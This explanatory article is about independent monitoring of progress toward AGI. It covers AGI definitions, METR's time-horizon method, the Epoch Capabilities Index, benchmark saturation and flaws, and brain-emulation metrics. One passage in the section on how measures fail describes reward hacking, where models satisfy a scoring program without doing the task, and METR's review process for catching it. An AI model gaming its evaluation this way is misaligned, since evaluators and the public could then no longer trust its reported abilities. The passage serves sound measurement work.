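# Independent monitoring of progress toward artificial general intelligence

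## What is being monitored, and why by outsiders?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technology, and Shane Legg, unaware of that article, came up with it again in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now say they intend to build such a system. Independent monitors track how close the companies are getting and report their findings to governments and the public. A monitor counts as independent only if the companies it reports on do not own it, run it or pay for its findings.

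The public can learn little from industry announcements about how close AGI is. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived", as The Free Press Journal reported in *'AGI Has Arrived'*. Huang had said once before that AGI had been achieved, but he was then referring to an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports those earlier remarks, along with OpenAI president Greg Brockman's statement that he is "70 to 80% there" and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's rejection of the whole framing. All three were considering much the same technology, and a good part of their disagreement is about what "AGI" means.

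### What counts as AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its tests come from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities, and draw in particular on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts intelligence into broad abilities and many narrow ones. Ten broad abilities each carry 10% of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. The paper leaves out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, and warns that the score does not directly predict how much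 work AI will automate.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", grades AI systems by how well they perform and by how wide a range of tasks they perform at that level. A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" means the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The comparison is with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. In September 2023 Morris and her colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging", one level above "No AI". They did not specify which tasks make up the test or what share of them a system must pass, and they called for a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks. Until that benchmark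 exists, assigning a model to a level is a matter of judgement.

A third definition, the most demanding, comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI researchers, economists, policy specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists had to imagine a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote instead describes "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which sets a higher standard of human performance but a looser requirement for the range of jobs. The high bar makes it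 less surprising that the panel's median expert expects AGI around 2050, if it comes this century at all, while executives announce it now.

What a monitor records as progress depends on which of these definitions it uses. If a new model began to prove theorems that have defeated mathematicians, its psychometric score would not change, because GPT-5 already had the full ten points for mathematics. On DeepMind's ladder, the model's rating in mathematics would rise, but its general rating would stay the same until most other tasks caught up. The LEAP panel treats mathematics as one occupation, and the model has to outperform human workers in all of them. If the same model gained a lasting memory, its psychometric score could rise by as much as ten points. If its running costs fell by 90%, only the LEAP definition would reflect the change.

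The choice of human comparison group matters too, as does the length of the tasks. In their newer framework, Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas the 2023 levels used adults skilled at the task. A system could beat the median of that broad sample on programming problems and still lose to most programmers. In its briefing *AGI*, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, reserves the term for AI that does nearly all non-physical work to an expert's standard, "including complex, months-long projects". METR's definition therefore covers the ability to stay on course through a long project, which a battery of short cognitive tests can hardly measure.

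Some people would drop the term AGI altogether. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI abilities develop unevenly, so no clear point marks the arrival of AGI, and that policy should track specific dangerous capabilities: sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. It also argues that a system might threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car. That example is weaker than it looks, since all three definitions above exclude physical work. But the broader point holds for anyone deciding when a safeguard should take effect, because a system can have a low general score and still be far more capable at one dangerous skill. General measures are still useful because companies keep claiming AGI, or progress toward it, and someone needs to be able to check those claims.

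### Monitoring, forecasting, evaluating and auditing

The term "monitoring" is used for several kinds of work that address different questions. In the strict sense, it means repeated observation. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as continuing that measurement over time. Monitoring shows the direction and speed of change. In November 2026, for instance, METR estimated that benchmark scores of models from the AI company Anthropic had been growing since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. A single test could not have shown this, though a trend alone does not show how long it will last.

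The public has to rely on forecasts for information about the future. Forecasters attach dates or probabilities to events that have not happened. LEAP's organisers prefer questions whose answers can eventually be checked, such as when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips (cited in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A government can plan around a set of probabilities, but until the date arrives, they are evidence of little beyond what informed people believe.

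An evaluation examines one system at one moment, under stated conditions that can greatly affect the result. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that a system has to work out without instructions it has seen before. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with its provider's own "harness" (the software that connects a model to its task) and 62.7% with the foundation's neutral one. Both scores are genuine, and a reader who knows the conditions can learn from them what the system can do, but not whether progress is speeding up or whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.

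That last question belongs to auditing, which compares a company or a system with a rule and ends in a verdict. Whittlestone and Clark point out that such a verdict becomes outdated because developers keep updating their products. For example, a facial recognition system that met a limit on bias last year may have been updated with many new photographs since. Auditors of AI therefore need monitoring as well. An audit also checks only what its rule covers, so if the rule omits some danger, a company can comply fully and the public will learn nothing about that danger.

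The vocabulary is not settled. In a 2019 study, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems for demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark call this a "periodic audit", but in the terms used here it is an evaluation of many systems at once.

### Why the companies' own figures are not enough

Developers know most about their own progress. In November 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that outsiders struggle to gauge the pace because most of the research happens inside the leading companies (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR had just spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal research at the company's invitation. It learned of three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October (The Indian Express, *How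 is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Someone testing only the products on sale would not have known that these models existed or that they were behind much of the speed-up.

Developers also have a financial interest in how their progress looks, which can tempt them to overstate or understate it. The Economist, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, suspected that some of the grandest claims were made "with at least one eye on marketing". The temptation to understate progress gets less attention. In 2024 OpenAI told its staff that it was at Level 1 of its own five-level scale, on the verge of Level 2. The scale ran from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation, and AGI did not appear on it. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, observed that this was a comfortable position, neither behind the competition nor alarmingly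 far ahead. This is a journalist's reading of OpenAI's motives, and nobody outside the company can confirm it.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is firmer evidence, because it put the incentive in writing. Microsoft's commercial rights covered only OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology, and OpenAI's board was to determine when the company had reached AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft from disputing it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording through the years. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, the two companies had agreed that AGI would mean systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, a test that did not measure cognitive ability. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April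 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison takes this to be the end of the clause. While the clause was in force, two companies with expert staff and lawyers did not leave the question to the developer alone, and the public has at least as much reason to want an independent judgment.

Another problem is that companies choose their own measures. In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic assessed the danger from AI that automates AI research, based partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed that section and judged that the survey provided "little evidence about the level of overall risk". It objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's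 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that much of the other evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration, was not public. By the autumn, staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while METR's estimate for the growth of benchmark scores was the 1.9 mentioned above. These figures are compatible because the first concerns a person's output and the second the rate at which models improve, but a company that picks its own measure can choose which one to publicize.

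Outsiders can still be wrong, since they see only what a company lets them see. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" from METR's report. The demand for outside checks is also not purely hostile, as Burnell and colleagues, who work or worked for a developer, want an independent third party to audit both the test questions and the results.

### The 2021 proposal for government monitoring

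Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic made the fullest early case that governments should do this monitoring. They complained that developments in AI kept surprising governments. Facial recognition had spread through private firms such as Clearview AI, and deepfake videos had become easy to make, before officials had the information or tools to respond. Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI they relied on occasional meetings of experts, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too ad hoc and slow.

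They wanted governments to track both AI already in use, looking for bias, fragility and other harms, and the research that would lead to the next systems. For research, they proposed counting publications by field, following scores on standard tests, and tracking the inputs: computing power, data, money and talent. Computing power especially interested them because it was closely related to what a finished language model could do, so a large purchase might give early warning of a powerful model. They also suggested closely studying particular domains, such as medical diagnosis for Britain's National Health Service, or software that recognises the same pedestrian on different cameras.

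The proposed uses of monitoring were mostly practical. Regulators could check whether products comply with the law and publish rankings of AI systems, modeled on the Energy Star label for efficient appliances. Officials could compare their country's research with that of others, direct grants to neglected fields, standardize impact assessments, and notice dangerous or promising developments early enough to prepare.

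They favoured a hybrid in which governments would set the objectives and keep the core datasets and search tools in public hands, while universities and companies did specialised parts of the work under contract. In-house staff would learn enough to advise the rest of government. They most feared a measurement body with no connection to decision-makers, so they advised starting with small pilot projects, each with a named policy need and an official who wanted the results. They predicted that if governments did nothing, the private sector would fund monitoring schemes that suited its own commercial interests.

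In a footnote, the 2021 plan ruled out privileged access to companies' internal information, so governments would examine only what an ordinary customer could buy. That was a reasonable way to reassure industry at the time, but by late 2026 it excluded the systems that mattered most for the pace of progress, because no customer could buy them.

Governments have since built part of what Whittlestone and Clark asked for. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023, now called the AI Security Institute, and NIST formed an AI safety consortium in the United States. METR belongs to the consortium, works with the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Britain also backed the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international group of scientists, first published in January 2025. But ETV Bharat noted in November 2026 that details about the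 technology and its risks had come primarily from AI companies, which the Trump administration had encouraged to police themselves.

Bodies outside government do much of the remaining work. Stanford University's AI Index compiles figures on research and industry, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades the companies on safety. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it free access to their models, and it publishes each assessment when it is complete. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) covers three months. The table gives one example of each kind of monitor.

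| Kind of monitor | Example | Main funder | Reporting interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic index | AI Index | Stanford University, with outside sponsors | Yearly |
| Nonprofit evaluator | METR | Donations | Irregular, by model or company |
| Survey group | Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | Philanthropic grants | Monthly surveys |
| Government institute | AI Security Institute | UK government | Irregular |
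| International panel | International AI Safety Report | UK government | Yearly, with shorter updates |
| Campaign group | Future of Life Institute (AI Safety Index) | Private donations | Roughly twice a year |

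## How is progress measured, and when do the measures fail?

The most widely cited measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost the chart that plots it. A two-hour horizon is easy to misread because the two hours are how long a human expert takes to do the task, not how long the model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

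### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first times how long people take to do each task. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a Python program with a graphics processor, takes a specialist about eight hours, according to a review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needed one hour and another needed four, it records two hours. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

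Next, METR connects the model to a "scaffold", software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. METR makes adjustments on a small practice set, then runs the model six times on each task. The thousand or so runs should in theory take about a day, but METR needs at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs and reviewers have to check for cheating.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

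p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s · log₂(H / t)))

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% horizon, and s determines how steeply p falls each time t doubles. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero and p is one half.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. It succeeds on about 35% of four-hour tasks, which are one doubling beyond the horizon, and about 65% of one-hour tasks. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so at the 80% horizon s · log₂(H / t) equals ln 4, or about 1.386. The 80% horizon is therefore 120 / 2^(1.386 / 0.6), or about 24 minutes. With a slope of 1.2 it would be about 54 minutes, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ a lot in how reliable they are on shorter tasks.

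By the same formula, the 99% horizon of the first model would be about 36 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could change the result substantially. A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks close to its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, METR found that the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

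### From horizons to a growth rate

METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates. A horizon that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) per year. METR's first chart, in March 2025, showed a doubling time of about seven months (196 days), or a factor of 3.6 per year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023, a factor of about 7 per year, and 89 days for those released since 2024, a factor of about 17. Over two years, horizons would become 13 times as long at 196 days per doubling and almost 300 times as long at 89 days.

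| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

All rows but the last come from the January release. METR added Opus 4.6 in February and corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, so the exact values have since changed.

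Some of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks. On the old task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. With the new set, METR lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks are better but concedes that it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

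Equal steps on the chart may also not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easier range between GPT-4 (March 2023) and OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), which had a horizon of about 40 minutes. Some of the rapid growth in that period may therefore be due more to how difficulty varies across the tasks than to improvement in the models.

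Another weakness is that METR treats the human timings as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous blog post from late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in these timings through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%.

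If every estimate of how long a task takes a human is wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it distorts the growth rate. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and real growth would be faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data. For now, the doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon, though it depends on the tasks and the period chosen.

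### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few benchmarks are useful for comparing GPT-4 with the newest models, because those that suited GPT-4 are now too easy and those that challenge today's models would have been far too hard for GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, addresses this by jointly estimating the difficulty of benchmarks and the capability of models. As of June 2026, its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combined 41 benchmarks into one number per model. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Google DeepMind funded that paper and some of its staff helped write it, but Epoch AI says the index is an independent product to which it holds full rights.

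The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a its steepness. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. This is the same curve as METR's. The difference is that METR gets the difficulty of a task from a human with a stopwatch, while Epoch infers it from the scores of the models.

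Epoch AI illustrates steepness with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a steepness of 0.08, and a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a steepness of 0.21, and the same increase takes only 13 points. Steep benchmarks are therefore better at separating models of similar ability, but they are useful over a narrower range of ability.

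A made-up example shows how the index compares models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50% on benchmark X, a newer one scores 73%, and the benchmark's steepness is 0.1. The newer model is then 10 points more capable. If it scores 50% on a harder benchmark, Y, then Y is 10 points more difficult than X. A third model takes only Y, which has the same steepness, and scores 73%, so it is 20 points more capable than the old model. In practice, Epoch estimates all capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses at once, using a Bayesian method that also gives a range of plausible values for each. The method does not use a model's release date, maker or computing power, so assumptions about these cannot have produced a trend over time.

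Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. In September 2026 it put GPT-6 Astra at 167 and estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. The size of a point is arbitrary, because Epoch could have chosen any two anchor values, but growth rates from different periods can be compared. An earlier Epoch analysis found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

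According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the index roughly corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, 14 points a year is one doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023. This match is weaker evidence than it would be if the conversion had not come from comparing the two measures.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the distances between scores on the index, as with IQ, depend on modelling assumptions. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but nothing outside the statistical model confirms this. The objection matters little for ranking models, but it is more serious for claims that progress has sped up, because those depend on the distances. Epoch AI calls the work an early attempt and notes that its paper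 tested for acceleration with a single breakpoint, whereas real acceleration may be gradual. The estimated speed-up can also depend heavily on which breakpoint is chosen. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that, with Anthropic's own version of the index, moving the breakpoint from one model to the next changed the estimate from 1.86 to 4.28 times.

Companies can also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) do this more aggressively. Epoch AI supplements the developers' figures with its own tests and independent leaderboards. This limits cherry-picking but does not stop companies from optimising for the tests.

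The standard index's biggest gap for tracking AGI is that it has no human baseline, so readers cannot tell whether a score of 167 is near or far from human ability. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a reworking from outside Epoch, adds human baselines. It also uses more benchmarks, leaves out eight that people find easy, and scores a model separately at each setting of thinking effort. Its values differ from Epoch's because of these choices, on which reasonable people can disagree.

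### A score with a human endpoint

On the psychometric scale used by Hendrycks and colleagues, 100% represents a well-educated adult. Each domain is scored out of ten, and these scores show where GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
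| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points gained, while the scores for storing memories, retrieving them and speed did not improve. The total does not show this difference. Extending the line between the two models, which came out 29 months apart, would wrongly predict a score of 100% in early 2029. Reading, writing and mathematics are already at their maximum scores, and the total cannot pass 90% until a model learns to store memories.

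Equal weighting is also a choice, which Hendrycks and colleagues made to favour breadth. They add the domain scores, so strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. If they multiplied the scores instead, on the view that a mind without lasting memory is not generally intelligent, both models would score zero.

The paper describes many narrow abilities, such as recalling the gist of a film or following a correction in later conversations, and assessors can score them using the best tests available at the time instead of a fixed set of questions. A company cannot easily train its model on a test that does not yet exist, and the score is unlikely to become outdated as a dataset does. However, two assessors could use different tests and reach different totals for the same model, and manual assessment is slow. The paper covers only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it gives no score for GPT-6 Astra.

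### How measures fail

A benchmark stops being useful when the best models get nearly everything right. By the ECI formula, on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a gain of 5 ECI points raises a model's score from 50% to 74%, but raises a score of 98% to only a little over 99%. If the benchmark has 100 questions, the second improvement is about one extra correct answer, which could be luck.

Writing harder questions helps only if there are enough of them. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, questions of similar difficulty measure precisely, but only within a narrow range. Varying the difficulty widely covers a broader range but leaves only a few questions at each level, so the results are noisy. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports the effect of saturation across 37 benchmarks of what models can do without first writing out their reasoning (their "chain of thought", or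 CoT). Astra saturated ten of them, scoring at least 98%, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and the S-shaped curve no longer fitted well.

Saturation can affect the ECI too, even though the index has no maximum. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so the index continually needs tests that the best models still partly fail.

Sometimes a benchmark's tasks are flawed. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software and runs tests on their repairs. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Nobody can tell from a score alone how much flawed tests lowered it or leaked problems raised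 it.

For the January release, METR also removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily earn the points without doing the work. METR rightly published the old and new results side by side, because readers could otherwise easily have mistaken the shift in the trend for a change in the models.

Test conditions can matter as much as the model, as GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. Comparing one company's score on its own harness with another's on the neutral one could suggest a gap that doesn't exist. When METR moved its tests to the British institute's software, Inspect, it ran five models both ways on the same tasks. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 had success rates that differed by more than chance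 would explain, and on the newer tasks METR found hardly any difference for the three models it tried. Evaluators should keep the conditions fixed, or run both versions for a while when they have to change. Epoch publishes one value per model based on its best score on each benchmark, as *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes. This tends to favour models tested in many ways.

The time horizon measure is especially short of long tasks. To find where a model starts to fail, METR needs tasks both easier and harder than that point. Its January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed only five of them under timed conditions. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR could barely locate its limit, and the estimate's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that this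 interval leaves open whether progress had sped up that winter. David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it also posted a notice there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating makes the shortage of long tasks worse. A model may find the scoring program and satisfy it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review them and decide on the final score. The right score isn't obvious, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task without cheating. Suppose a model passes six of ten long tasks, two of them by cheating. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts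 as failure, and 50% (four of eight) if the reviewers drop both runs. With few long tasks, this decision alone can move the time horizon by hours, so a monitor should publish all three results.

Measures can also fail when people change how they work. METR has timed software developers on individual tasks to study how much AI speeds them up. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, so the time each task takes has become a poor measure of how much they get done.

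### General ability and easily checked tasks

Nearly all these measures use tasks that a computer can grade, and AI companies train models on the same kind of task. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This is easy in mathematics and coding, but hard when nobody can quickly judge whether an answer was good. Models have therefore had the most practice on the tasks that are easiest to test, so benchmarks tend to overstate their general ability. Making the tasks longer does not remove this bias.

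METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real work, which usually involves other people and goals that no program can score. In follow-up research, it found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also found that agents do much worse when someone judges their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. A brief summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), reports that the software's maintainers rejected half of the SWE-bench solutions that had passed the tests, because the code was poor or ignored the project's conventions.

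AI agents can succeed less often on real work than METR's measure suggests. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about six hours for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, meaning that the model could complete about half of tasks that take a person six hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete actual research tasks on their own. In March, months after GPT-5.2's release, their estimated success rate was 23% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 13% on those that would take four to eight hours. By October, the rates had risen to 46% and 35%.

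Part of the difference may come from whose hours are counted. METR times contractors who have never seen the project, and believes that its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would need. If OpenAI is counting its own researchers' hours, each hour represents more work. The kind of work also matters. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models, so no single time horizon describes their performance.

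The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do, and that the gap is growing. He cites OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success, which grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's published percentages, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives a rough 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, fairly close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This fits Naam's claim about reliability, but it also shows that his conclusion depends on the success rate he chose. The calculation uses only two points for each month, and the 80% figures are far below the shortest tasks in the data,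 so they could easily be wrong. There is good evidence that benchmarks overstate current ability on real work, but the evidence that they overstate its growth rate is still limited and comes from one company over a few months.

In November, METR tried to close the gap with a new set of tests that has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented evidence on how well public models do work that matters for AI research, and warned that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked the models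 to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results come closer than a coding test to what most people mean by general intelligence, but they are much harder to track over time. METR's own researchers had to assess the designs, and their standards may change as they see better ones. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests in the same report and said much more work is needed. If monitors want to track judgement as they track coding, they will have to pay experts to grade the same kinds of work every few months, preferably without telling them which model or person produced it.

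## Which research fields have to be watched besides machine learning?

Time horizons and capability indices measure finished AI systems, nearly all of them language models, so someone who watches only these measures can miss an advance made elsewhere. In 2012, a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Chipmakers had been improving such cards for years, but someone who read only AI papers would have had little reason to follow that work.

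Other fields could contribute to AGI in different ways. Better chips contribute directly to language models. Brain emulation, the attempt to run a working copy of a brain on a computer, could in principle produce general intelligence without a language model. Cognitive science, the study of how minds perceive, remember and reason, may supply ideas for abilities that models still lack, such as lasting memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero. Robotics matters most to people who think AGI should include physical work, which the main definitions leave out.

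### Brains recorded, mapped and simulated

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give the fullest recent measurements of progress in neuroscience in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They track three kinds of work: recording neurons in living animals, mapping the connections between neurons after death, and running computer models built from the results. They call a model an emulation only if it reproduces the brain's behavior through the same internal processes, at a chosen level of detail, and a simulation if it only produces the same outputs. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary.

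| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Recorded at once, neuron by neuron | Mapped down to single connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 (whole nervous system) | about 50% | whole nervous system, about ten times |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | about 80% | whole brain imaged, corrections under way |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | upper third of the brain | whole brain |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 1% | 1 cubic millimetre (0.2%) |
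| Human | about 86 billion | about 100 neurons per probe | 1 cubic millimetre (0.00007%) |

The recording percentages overstate what has been achieved because they don't account for speed. The mouse figure comes from a microscope that imaged a million neurons only twice a second, far too slowly to catch individual electrical spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore also multiply the number of neurons by the number of readings per neuron per second, which they cap at 200. By that measure, the mouse recording captured 2 million readings per second out of a possible 14 billion, or about 0.014%. Recording capacity has grown roughly a hundredfold since 2008, and another hundredfold gain would raise the mouse figure to only 1.4%.

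Mapping has fewer physical limits, since dead tissue doesn't have to be imaged quickly, and it has become much cheaper. The cost per neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the original roundworm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work, largely because AI now traces most of the neurons and people only correct its mistakes. In the fruit fly, human labour fell from 11.2 hours per neuron in 2018 to 19 minutes in a later project. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. These estimates are probably too low for now, because mammalian neurons are larger and more complex. When researchers mapped the cubic millimetre of human tissue, experts spent over three and a half hours correcting each neuron, and the first release had only 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000.

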